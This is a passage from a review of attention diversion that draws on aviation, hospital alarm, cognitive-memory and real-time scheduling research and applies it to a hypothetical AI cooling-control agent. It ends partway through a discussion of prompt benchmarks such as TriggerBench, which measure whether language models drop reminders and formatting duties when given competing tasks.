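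Much of the evidence concerns a cockpit display called a highway in the sky, which draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. Wickens and Alexander brought the early simulator studies together in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management in Synthetic Vision Displays* (2009). They were concerned that pilots who follow such a tunnel may miss a hazard outside the window. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 35 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft blocking the runway. When the event was outside the window and truly surprising, pilots missed it 55% of the time with the tunnel display and 26% without it.

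Surprise also mattered, as pilots missed 50% of outside events that had no precedent in the experiment but only 23% of those that followed an earlier failure. The evidence on location is less consistent. In the conference paper, pilots missed events outside the window more often than those on their instruments, but in the longer journal article, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), the overall averages showed the opposite.

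An earlier experiment found the opposite of tunnelling. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had 40 pilots fly three simulated approaches. In the last, a storm on the navigation map changed direction shortly before the pilots had to choose between two routes. Afterwards, 60% of the pilots using a tunnel display said they had noticed the change, compared with 20% of those using ordinary guidance.

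The two results are compatible. Pilots with the tunnel strayed from the route by 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres for the others, so they probably had more time to look around. The storm was also on a map in the corner of the same screen, whereas the events in the pooled studies were outside the window. People doing an engaging task may therefore miss some events but notice others more easily. Iani and Wickens's percentages are rough, though, because there were only five pilots in each combination of conditions.

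The severity of the storm had no detectable effect on whether pilots noticed it. A spoken warning from air traffic control raised the share who reported noticing the change from 40% to 80% with the tunnel and from none to 40% without it. The importance of a demand can influence a person's choice between demands only if the person has noticed it.

Spoken messages can also distract people from more important work. Pilots learn to fly the aircraft first, navigate second and communicate third, but Iani and Wickens cite studies in which radio calls displaced navigation. They also cite an analysis that found poor task management among the underlying causes of 23% of aircraft accidents over ten years.

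Alarms do not always regain an operator's attention either. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, by Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, describes simulator experiments in which operators became absorbed in a disagreement with an automated system and neglected both visual and auditory alarms. This is a problem for designers because an alarm meant to free the operator's attention needs some of that attention to work.

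Wickens and colleagues built a model that predicts where pilots look from how conspicuous an event is, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely a change is and how much it would matter. Its predictions correlated at 0.72 with miss rates across six conditions from the pooled studies. Eye movements and visual prominence are specific to human vision, and there is no reason to expect an AI agent to find a three-dimensional picture compelling. But an agent that chooses which sensor to query also has to weigh the likelihood of a change against its importance, and each query takes a step it could have used for something else. If it queries only the sources that change often, it will neglect the one that signals a rare fault.

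### The cost of interruption and resumption

After an interruption, a person has to remember what they were doing and how far they had got. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick measured this in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014). Their participants repeated a cycle of seven steps, using the letters of the word "unravel" to remember the order. Each step required a simple judgement about a letter and a digit on the screen, such as whether the letter was a vowel. The screen did not show which step came next.

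Occasional interruptions required participants to type a short string of characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People lost their place, but they made no more mistakes in the judgements themselves than they did without interruptions.

Altmann and Trafton had proposed an explanation in *Memory for Goals* (2002). In their theory, a goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal controls what a person does next. They approximate it as

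m = ln(n / √T)

where m is activation, n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since the goal was formed. If someone brings a goal to mind 4 times in 4 seconds, its activation is ln(4/2), or 0.69. After another 45 seconds on something else, it is ln(4/7), or −0.56. A newer goal can easily exceed that, unless something in the surroundings brings the old one back. Rehearsing the goal before switching helps, as does leaving a reminder in view.

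This decay is a feature of human memory, so the formula gives no reason to expect the same curve in an AI controller. Text in a context window doesn't fade over time, and a harness can record exactly which step the agent had reached. But any system that switches tasks before finishing one needs a record of where it stopped and something that makes it go back. An agent can also lose its place, for a different reason, if the harness summarises its history.

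### Prospective memory

Einstein and McDaniel developed the standard laboratory test of prospective memory in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (1990). Participants did a short-term memory task in which they learned and recalled lists of words. They also had to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. The experimenter did not remind them, so they had to notice for themselves that a word in the memory task was also the cue to press the key.

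Older and younger adults did about equally well. In later experiments, the same researchers asked people to act after a set time, and older adults did worse. These tasks had no word to prompt people, so they had to remember on their own to check the clock.

People can forget an intention within seconds. In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2003) had participants notice a cue but wait 5 to 40 seconds before acting on it. Participants forgot more often when they had to divide their attention during the delay or when another task interrupted them. The air traffic controller near Reagan National Airport who meant to warn the jet later was in a similar position.

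Virtual Week, a board game introduced in Rendell and Craik's *Virtual Week and Actual Week* (2000), combines these demands. Players roll a die to move around a board, and each circuit represents a day. They make everyday choices prompted by event cards, such as what to eat for breakfast, while trying to remember 10 tasks each day. Four tasks are regular, such as taking medicine at a certain meal, four change from day to day, and two require the player to watch a stopwatch. PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's test for AI agents, also uses a simulated week.

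In a board game that simulates a week, older players remembered fewer tasks than younger ones. On comparable tasks during a real week, the older group did better. Daily life has routines and reminders that the game lacks, so a score in the game may be a poor guide to performance outside it. The same caution applies to an AI agent's score.

Airline pilots have especially clear written procedures, which makes omissions easier to spot. *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* (2007), by the psychologist Key Dismukes and a colleague, draws on three studies. In one, researchers studied the Boeing 737's written procedures, joined classroom and simulator training at two airlines, and watched crews from the cockpit on many flights. The procedures list actions in a neat order, but on real flights crews have to put off steps when someone calls on the radio or a condition is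 not yet met.

If a crew delays setting the flaps because there is slush on the taxiway, the pilots lose the usual prompt and have to remember the flaps later, while doing whatever normally comes next. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) examined 75 memory failures that airline crews had reported to a confidential safety database. In 74 of them, the crew had forgotten to do something they intended to do, and in the other, they had forgotten information from the past. The reports are voluntary and cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

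Age affects performance on some of these tasks, and tiredness can disrupt the rehearsal people use to remember an intention. The remaining difficulty comes from how the work is arranged, because a task becomes due while the person is doing something else and nobody asks for it. An AI controller with standing duties works under the same arrangement. If its harness prompts for a deferred duty only once, the duty is as easily lost as it is under a cockpit procedure that prompts only once.

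### Alarm fatigue

An alarm should remove the need to remember to look, but frequent alarms that need no action can cause alarm fatigue, a weaker or slower response to later alarms. The best counts of such alarms come from hospitals.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Trained reviewers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

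An alarm can also be correct but need no action, such as a brief fall in oxygen that ends on its own. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more such alarms in the previous two hours.

#### Why most alarms can be false

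Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 checks involves a fault, and the monitor detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it would detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
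| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, about 4.7%, are real. Detecting every fault would barely change this share, because it would add only one real alarm. Reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share to about 33%.

Someone who expects the next alarm to be false will therefore be right 95% of the time, so the habit of ignoring alarms is partly rational. When 4.7% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile if the loss from a missed fault is more than about 21 times the loss from responding. If checking takes five minutes, ignoring the alarm makes sense for a fault that would waste an hour, but not for one that would shut down a data centre.

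People do not usually make this calculation. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Questionable Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Matching is a poor strategy without other information to tell the alarms apart. A person who responded to a random 4.7% of the alarms in the table would miss about 95% of the faults the monitor had detected.

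#### How many alarms an operator can handle

Industrial standards limit the number of alarms. The best known are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Their main benchmarks apply per operator.

| Situation | Alarms in 10 minutes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 | Very likely acceptable (both) |
| Normal operation | 2 | Manageable (EEMUA 191), or about the most that is manageable (ISA-18.2) |
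| Normal operation | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable (EEMUA 191) |
| Just after a major plant upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable (EEMUA 191) |
| Just after a major plant upset | 20–100 | Hard to cope with (EEMUA 191) |
| Just after a major plant upset | More than 100 | Excessive (EEMUA 191) |

ISA-18.2 also defines more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood, and recommends that a system spend less than 1% of its time in flood. The Milford Haven refinery was producing about 250 alarms every 10 minutes shortly before the explosion. In the San Francisco hospital, a nurse with two average beds would hear 374 audible alarms in 24 hours, or 2.6 every 10 minutes, which is above the manageable rate for a plant operator under ISA-18.2. The comparison is loose, since a nurse can silence many alarms quickly but also has patients to treat.

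An operator's job can be hard even when alarms are rare. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, observed six operators who controlled the power supply for railway lines in London. In 18 hours across two day shifts and two night shifts, there were only 22 alarms, or one every 49 minutes, which is very few by either standard. The operators nevertheless said their main challenge was to concentrate on alarms while fully occupied with other work, such as arranging for engineers to work safely on the track. The limits in the standards cover only alarms, so they leave out other work such as phone calls.

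Half of the 22 alarms were expected, because testing or maintenance had set them off. During these alarms, operators used the telephone more, probably to confirm details with the maintenance team, and usually saw no need to consult other sources. They told the researchers about unexpected alarms that they had first blamed on maintenance in the same area. Eleven expected alarms are too few to measure how often this happens, but a plausible innocent explanation is enough to cause the mistake, even without hundreds of false alarms.

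#### Nurses, thresholds or staffing

Many alarms come from badly chosen settings, although the term "alarm fatigue" suggests that the fault lies with the person. Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the heart-rate limits and other default settings on a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, and audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. This was because the settings changed, not because the staff became more attentive, and most of the earlier alarms had never been useful to them.

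Response times also varied with staffing in a larger video study by Bonafide and colleagues (2017), which followed 100 nurses, each caring for a child on a monitor. Only about 1 in 200 alarms needed action. Nurses with a single patient took a median of 3.5 minutes to respond, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with two or more. Nurses were not ignoring every alarm, since their median response to those that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm was 1.2 minutes.

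This study also suggests that response times depend partly on the nurse. They rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14.1 minutes in the eighth, perhaps because nurses got tired, though work may also have built up. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded about twice as fast as the others. More experienced nurses may have learned to discount alarms or been better at judging which ones could wait. Unlike in the 2015 study, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no detectable difference. Neither study assigned nurses to conditions at random, so they can't show how much each cause contributes.

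Rest may help a nurse late in a shift, but it would not change the numbers in the table of faults and false alarms, so that part of alarm fatigue also applies to an AI controller. If its context or training contains many false alarms, it has the same reason to discount the next one. Alarms also take up its time, whether or not it discounts them. An agent that spent 10 seconds on each of the refinery's 275 alarms would need almost 46 minutes to handle alarms that arrived in 11 minutes.

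## Scheduling theory: what keeps urgent work from waiting

Computers that run machinery often share one processor among several jobs, and some of those jobs can't wait. Scheduling theory, a branch of computer science, provides ways to work out in advance whether each job will finish on time. It makes no assumptions about memory or tiredness, so it applies to any AI controller that works through its jobs one at a time.

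### Priorities, deadlines and utilisation

The basic results come from Liu and Layland's 1973 paper *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, which studied computers that do repetitive control work, such as pointing an antenna at a spacecraft. In their model, each task has a run time C and a period T, the time between successive requests. The deadline for each request is the moment the next one arrives. The response time runs from the request to the end of the work, including any waiting. "Hard real-time" means that every response has to meet its deadline.

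A priority is a rank that determines which waiting task runs next. Liu and Layland assumed preemption, which means suspending work in progress so that more urgent work can run immediately. They proved that if any fixed ranking meets all the deadlines, so does the rate-monotonic ranking, which puts the task with the shortest period first.

Utilisation, U, is the share of time that the tasks need, which is the sum of C/T over all of them. For n tasks in rate-monotonic order, every deadline holds if

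U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The limit is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it approaches 0.69 as the number grows.

Suppose that the engineer asks the cooling agent a question every 90 seconds.

| Task | Run time | Period and deadline | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant check | 3 s | 30 s | 0.100 |
| Alarm round | 10 s | 60 s | 0.167 |
| Conversation turn | 45 s | 90 s | 0.500 |
| Total | | | 0.767 |

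The total is just under the three-task limit of 0.780, so with preemption every task meets its deadline. The limit is conservative because it has to hold for the worst combination of periods. With these periods, answers could take up to 61 seconds, raising utilisation to 0.944, without any task missing its deadline. Liu and Layland also proved that a scheduler can use all the available time if it always runs the task with the nearest deadline. This rule, called earliest-deadline-first, would allow answers of 66 seconds.

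### Worst-case response time

Utilisation does not show how long a particular task may have to wait. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give an extreme example of two tasks whose deadlines equal their run times. If both come due together, one will be late, even if the processor is idle for the rest of the day. They calculate the worst-case response time R of each task instead:

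R = C + B + Σ⌈R/T⌉C

The C outside the sum is the task's own run time. B is the longest time that lower-priority work can block the task. The sum has one term for each higher-priority task, using that task's T and C, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each term is the number of times that higher-priority task can come due during the wait, multiplied by its run time.

Because R is on both sides, the equation is usually solved by guessing a value and recalculating until the result stops changing. A conversation turn takes at least 45 seconds. In that time, two coolant checks and one alarm round can come due, which brings the total to 45 + 6 + 10 = 61 seconds. In 61 seconds, three checks and two rounds can come due, which brings it to 45 + 9 + 20 = 74 seconds. Nothing further comes due within 74 seconds, so R is 74 seconds.

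The calculation changes if the agent has to finish each answer before doing anything else. A coolant check that comes due just after an answer begins then has a B of 45 seconds.

| Task | Deadline | Worst case with preemption | Worst case if answers run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant check | 30 s | 3 s | 48 s |
| Alarm round | 60 s | 13 s | 64 s |
| Conversation turn | 90 s | 74 s | 58 s |

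The load is the same in both cases, so an operator who measured only how busy the agent was would see no difference. Without preemption, the engineer's longest wait is 16 seconds shorter, but both background duties can miss their deadlines. The alarm round is late partly because two overdue coolant checks run ahead of it. If the harness merged those two checks into one, the alarm round would meet its deadline, but the coolant check would still be late.

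If the harness can insert a coolant check between steps, the agent doesn't need to be interruptible at every moment. The check meets its deadline as long as no step lasts more than 27 seconds. With 5-second steps, the check would finish in at most 8 seconds, including the wait.

Audsley and colleagues applied their method to another team's case study, an aircraft weapons system with 18 tasks. It guaranteed deadlines for all but one of them, while an older analysis had done so for only eight. The remaining task occasionally missed its deadline in simulations. A second task also missed once, although its predicted worst-case response time was 145 milliseconds against a deadline of 200. Audsley and colleagues suspected that the model had left out some of the operating system's own work. If that work made the second task's response time only 3.2% longer, four other tasks would come due again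 before it finished and delay it further. A small amount of unmodelled work can therefore cause a much larger delay.

### Priority inversion and watchdog timers

The formula is useful only if lower-priority work can't block a task for long. That condition failed on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed on 4 July 1997. A few days into the mission its computer began to reset itself, according to *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), an emailed summary of a conference talk. Reeves (1997), who had led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in a reply with the same title.

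A high-priority task distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments. It shared a message system with a low-priority weather task, and each task had to lock part of that system while using it. On Mars, medium-priority tasks sometimes preempted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then had to wait for the weather task, which was waiting for the medium-priority tasks. Engineers call this priority inversion because less urgent work delays more urgent work.

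The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily gets the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then finish quickly and release the lock. The operating system already had this option, but its makers had left it off by default to improve performance. Reeves's team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. Its prelaunch tests had covered only the highest data rates the team expected, and the rates on Mars were higher.

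The same inversion could happen in a group of AI agents. Suppose the coolant check needs a building-control tool that accepts one user at a time. If a report-writing agent has the tool open and can't continue until the engineer's conversation ends, the coolant check must also wait for the conversation, even though the harness ranks the check higher.

Pathfinder recovered because another task checked eight times a second whether the distribution task had finished, and reset the computer if it had not. This check worked as a watchdog timer, which triggers a recovery action when an expected signal does not arrive in time. Jones wrote that each reset lost data. Reeves said that data already collected survived, but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day.

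A watchdog for the cooling agent could start the standby pump, or page a person, if no flow reading arrived for 40 seconds. It would have to run outside the agent's loop, or a long answer would delay it too. It should also check for the reading itself rather than a signal that the agent is running, because an agent in the middle of a conversation can still send that signal.

### How often to check

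An agent can do every check on time and still discover a fault late. If faults happen at random moments and the agent polls every p seconds, a fault waits p/2 seconds on average for the next poll, and p seconds at most. A poll that takes c seconds uses c/p of the agent's time. For the 3-second coolant check, this gives:

| Interval | Mean wait | Longest wait | Share of the agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
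| 60 s | 30 s | 60 s | 5% |
| 30 s | 15 s | 30 s | 10% |
| 15 s | 7.5 s | 15 s | 20% |
| 6 s | 3 s | 6 s | 50% |

Halving the wait doubles the cost. With a check every 10 seconds, some of the engineer's answers would already miss their 90-second deadline.

The time to detect a fault includes both the wait for the next poll and any delay in running it. If a pump fails just after one poll, the next may not be due for 30 seconds. That poll then takes up to 3 seconds with preemption and up to 48 without it, so the agent could take up to 33 seconds to detect the fault with preemption and up to 78 without it. In the example, the racks shut down 120 seconds after the pump fails.

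Notifications avoid this wait with little overhead when events are rare. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, estimated that a computer would have to poll tens of thousands of times a second to respond as fast as it does with interrupts, the hardware form of notifications. Their paper is mainly about what happens when interrupts arrive too often.

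### Receive livelock and load shedding

Mogul and Ramakrishnan studied computers that forward packets of data between networks. Each arriving packet could interrupt the processor, and interrupts took priority over all other work. When packets arrived fast enough, the processor spent all its time receiving them and had none left to forward them. In this condition, called receive livelock, the computer's queues filled up and it discarded packets it had already partly processed. One test machine, running a firewall program, performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded almost nothing at about 6,000.

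An AI controller could reach the same state if its harness made it respond to every alarm on arrival. At 10 seconds per alarm, six alarms a minute would take all of its time. It would acknowledge each alarm and never start the standby pump, even though alarms had top priority.

Mogul and Ramakrishnan stopped the livelock by changing how the system took in packets. An interrupt now only started a round of polling, and further interrupts stayed off until the round ended. Each source had a quota of packets per round, and quotas of 10 to 20 worked best. When the firewall program's queue was 75% full, the system stopped taking in packets until the queue fell to 25%. If the firewall program hung, a timer turned input back on after about a millisecond.

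These changes protected only the packet work. In another test, an ordinary program made no measurable progress during a flood of packets until Mogul and Ramakrishnan capped the share of processor time that packet handling could use. A developer could similarly cap the time an AI controller spends on messages, which would leave time for its background duties however many people wrote to it.

The full queue made the system discard excess packets as they arrived, before it had done any work on them. This is load shedding, dropping or postponing some work so that the rest can finish. Load shedding is unavoidable once utilisation exceeds 1. If a second engineer began asking questions as often as the first, the cooling agent's utilisation would be 1.267, and no schedule could meet every deadline. The agent loses little time if it immediately asks the second engineer to wait, but abandoning an answer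 after 40 seconds wastes those 40 seconds.

Earliest-deadline-first performs badly under such an overload. In *ProServe*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared scheduling rules on servers that run language models for many users. When load was light, earliest-deadline-first met more response-time targets than running the shortest jobs first. Above a certain load, its performance dropped sharply because many requests became urgent at once and then timed out together. The rule ranks requests only by deadline, so it does not identify which ones matter least.

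### Mixed criticality

A rate-monotonic ranking doesn't show this either, because it depends only on how often a task comes due. The coolant check happens to be both the most frequent task and the most important, but if the engineer asked a short question every 20 seconds, the ranking would put the conversation first.

Aircraft makers have to account for importance when one processor runs both flight-critical and minor functions. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, observed that engineers set larger run-time limits when they need more certainty that a task won't exceed them. He therefore gave each task several worst-case run times, from an ordinary estimate to a very cautious one. When engineers check whether a critical task will meet its deadline, they use the cautious figures for every task that can delay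 it, but they use the ordinary figures when checking a minor task.

In Vestal's example, a minor task comes due every 2 time units and takes 1 unit by the ordinary estimate or 2 by the cautious one. A critical task comes due every 4 units and takes 1. The rate-monotonic ranking puts the minor task first, which by the cautious estimate leaves no time for the critical task. If the critical task goes first, it meets its deadline by the cautious estimate, and the minor task meets its own by the ordinary estimate.

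Vestal tested the method on three workloads from real aircraft systems, although he had to infer some of the ordinary estimates. Under the traditional analysis, all run times could grow by 8%, 24% and 7% before the guarantee failed. With his best method, they could grow by 20%, 76% and 70%.

Later designs respond to overruns as they happen. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) reviews a widely studied scheme with a normal mode and a high-criticality mode. If any task runs longer than its ordinary estimate, the system switches to the high-criticality mode and drops all low-criticality work. Under this scheme, an unexpectedly long conversation could not prevent a coolant check from running.

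The scheme can also neglect the less critical work completely. Burns and Davis note that in most papers with such modes, the system can only change towards higher criticality. Under that rule, one overlong answer would stop the cooling agent from talking to anyone again until somebody reset it. A developer would need to set a condition for returning to normal, or provide a reduced service in the meantime, such as a one-line message that the agent is busy.

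### Starvation and ageing

Starvation means that a task never runs, or waits almost indefinitely, because other work always goes first. If conversation outranks the background duties and the engineer keeps asking questions, the duties starve, which is the most severe form of attention diversion. Ranking the duties first protects the coolant, but a monthly filter inspection at the bottom of the list could still wait forever. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) warns that a language-model server that runs the shortest jobs first can likewise keep postponing a long one as new short ones arrive.

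The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, use it for requests that a server has suspended because its memory is full. They replayed 399 olympiad-level maths problems on three existing systems, and each left 21–23% of the requests stalled for more than a minute, with the longest pauses lasting 11 to 14 minutes. Their own system, Stint, prioritises the request that has been stalled longest, once it has waited at least 5 seconds, and doesn't suspend it again until it has produced 64 new tokens. With Stint, no request paused for more than 50 seconds. However, 74% of requests finished later than under one of the existing systems, with a median slowdown of 5%.

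Ageing would suit the filter inspection, which can wait a week but not a year. It would not protect a coolant check, because it ranks tasks by how long they have waited rather than how soon they are due. A new critical event would start at the back of the queue, behind any old request for a report.

### Preemption inside language-model servers

For an AI controller, preemption has to work both in the server that runs the model and in the harness that sends it requests. Servers can already preempt requests. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) explains that a modern server advances many requests together, one token at a time. It can therefore change which requests it is working on between any two tokens.

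Ordinary servers usually suspend a request because they run short of memory. While a model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Shi and colleagues put their size at about 2.4 gigabytes per 10,000 tokens for one mid-sized model. When memory runs out, the server suspends a request and either copies its stored results elsewhere or discards them and recomputes them later.

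Some research systems also preempt work based on urgency. In Huang and colleagues' system, a high-priority request can displace a low-priority one in the middle of its answer. *FlowPrefill* (2026) allows preemption earlier, while the model is still reading a prompt. It checks for more urgent work between the individual operations of the calculation, so an urgent request does not have to wait behind a long document. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) extends an existing system from two priority levels to as many as ten, though only in simulation.

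These systems can help the cooling agent only if its coolant check reaches the server as a separate request. In a single loop, the harness doesn't send the check until the answer has come back, so the server has nothing more urgent to switch to. If the harness sent the check separately, the server could often run both requests at once without suspending either, and formulas for a single processor would then overstate the wait.

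Separate requests create a different problem, because a suspended answer resumes from its saved state, which does not include what the coolant check has found in the meantime. Unless the harness passes the reading on, the agent could tell the engineer that cooling is normal while another request is starting the standby pump.

### Where the theorems stop applying

Liu and Layland assumed that requests come at regular intervals and that run times are constant, but called these their "least defensible" assumptions. Audsley and colleagues relaxed the first with a formula that requires only a minimum gap between requests. The formula still requires a maximum run time, and there is no natural limit on how long a language model takes to answer. Shi and colleagues compared three models, whose average output ranged from 314 to 2,173 tokens on conversational data and from 1,657 to 13,733 on competition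 maths problems. A developer can impose a limit, as aircraft systems do when they stop a task that has used up its time, but half an answer may be of no use to the engineer.

Preemption makes this uncertainty much less harmful. The sum in the response-time formula includes only higher-priority tasks, so the coolant check would still take 3 seconds even if an answer lasted an hour. Without preemption, the check could wait the whole hour. The check itself must also have a predictable run time. A short script that compares the flow with a threshold does, but a model that reasons about each reading may not.

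The theorems also assume that priorities are already known. An AI controller often has to judge urgency from text, such as an alarm message or a remark from the engineer. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) proposes that servers also rank requests by the urgency of their content. If the judgement is wrong, even a perfect scheduler will run the work in the wrong order. For example, a note that the flow on one loop is "a bit low" may matter more than a request that somebody has marked urgent. Researchers have also trained a policy for responding to alarms, in place of a fixed ranking.

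Ranking the check correctly guarantees that it runs, but the agent can still fail to act on the result, as it did in the invented coolant fault.

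## Prompt experiments: do language models drop a duty when given another task?

Researchers can study how a model fails to act on information it already has without building a full agent. They put a duty near the start of a prompt, add other work, and check whether the model still carries out the duty in its reply. Everything the model needs is in its context, so an unread sensor or a delayed check can't explain a miss. The drawback is that the duties are small, such as giving a reminder or avoiding commas, and the situation doesn't change while the model writes.

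### How TriggerBench works

Zhang and colleagues built TriggerBench from 488 scenarios. In each, the user mentions a fact or rule in passing (the constraint), and several unrelated exchanges follow. The user then makes a harmless remark (the trigger) that creates a problem only in combination with the constraint. In one scenario, a user shares their screen with a client on a video call and, 45 minutes later, says they are about to open their bank account. The model should remind them to stop sharing.

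The scenarios fall into five groups. Three cover things left in a temporary state, approaching deadlines, and rules the user has set. A fourth covers shortcuts in software, such as a disabled permission check. The fifth, attention recovery, is the closest to attention diversion. In these scenarios, the user breaks off a task to get help with somebody else's maths or coding problem, and the model should bring the user back to the original task once that problem is solved.

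Every scenario has a clean version and an overloaded version, which adds a request such as a question about how long a rent payment takes to clear. Many also have a negative version, in which the problem has already gone away, for example because the client mentioned the shared screen, and the model should stay silent. The deadline and attention recovery scenarios have no negative versions because Zhang and colleagues found no natural way to write them. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the right reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 94% of the time and with another 93%.

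The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included a general request for the reminders, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as unprompted. For the everyday scenarios, the instructions were to look out for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and tasks left unfinished after an interruption. The test therefore resembles a standing duty more than their description suggests. The prompt also included an instruction to answer the user's question "directly and concisely", which may have encouraged the model to leave the reminder out.

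### A short request at the wrong moment

Losses were largest in attention recovery. The table shows the share of the 56 attention recovery scenarios in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reminded the user about the suspended task.

| What the user said about the task | Conversation length | Clean | Overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would return to it | About 2,500 tokens | 96.4% | 23.2% |
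| They wanted a reminder | About 2,500 tokens | 98.2% | 73.2% |
| They would return to it | About 40,000 tokens | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| They wanted a reminder | About 40,000 tokens | 89.3% | 23.2% |

In the shorter conversations, the maths or coding problem had little effect on the reminder once it was over. The clean version includes that interruption, and GPT-4.1 still gave the reminder in 54 of 56 scenarios. The extra request in the overloaded version added only about 18 tokens, but it cut the number of reminders to 13. Whether the model gave the reminder depended mostly on whether something else needed an answer when the reminder was due.

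An explicit request for a reminder is the closest match to an assigned duty. It raised the model's score under overload to 41 of 56, so the model still missed about a quarter. With explicit requests in the other groups, overload lowered GPT-4.1's score by 12 percentage points on the user's rules and by 30 on deadlines.

Some of the misses may be reasonable. In one scenario, the user has been drafting a colleague's performance review, and the added request is for a template for a different report. A human assistant might assume that the user had decided what to do next. Without a negative version, where no reminder is needed, the attention recovery results don't show whether a model judged the situation well or reminds everybody.

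### Reasoning, false alarms and cautious instructions

Across all the groups, the drop in performance under overload varied widely between models. The last column shows how often each model stayed silent in the negative versions.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
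| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning lost less than 7 points under overload, but it also gave a needless reminder in 56% of the negative cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may adopt a habit of always reminding. The GPT-5.2 results do not support reasoning as the cause, since the model gave needless reminders slightly more often (57%) with reasoning turned off. High reasoning did raise its score under overload by 27 points.

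A needless reminder in a chat gives the user one more sentence to read. A cooling agent that made the same mistake would keep reacting to faults that somebody had already fixed, and its operator might well tell it to be more careful. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of instruction on a subset of 260 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalized, and they told GPT-4o, which rarely gave reminders, to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance.

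| Model and instruction | Clean | Overloaded | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), standard | 99% | 92% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), warned about false alarms | 95% | 57% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 60% | 19% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o, told to be vigilant | 88% | 65% | 53.3% |

The warning lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 4 points when nothing competed with the reminder, but by 35 points when something did. An operator who tested the new instruction in conversations without a competing task would see fewer false alarms and hardly any extra misses, and would discover the larger drop only when the agent was busy.

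A better design can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. Bei and colleagues did this by adding their memory system to Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested on PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's simulated week.

### Formatting rules and extra questions

A model can also drop a duty within a single reply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added trivia questions, multiple-choice questions, maths problems or an article to summarise. Simple programs checked whether the replies to over 8,000 prompts followed the rule.

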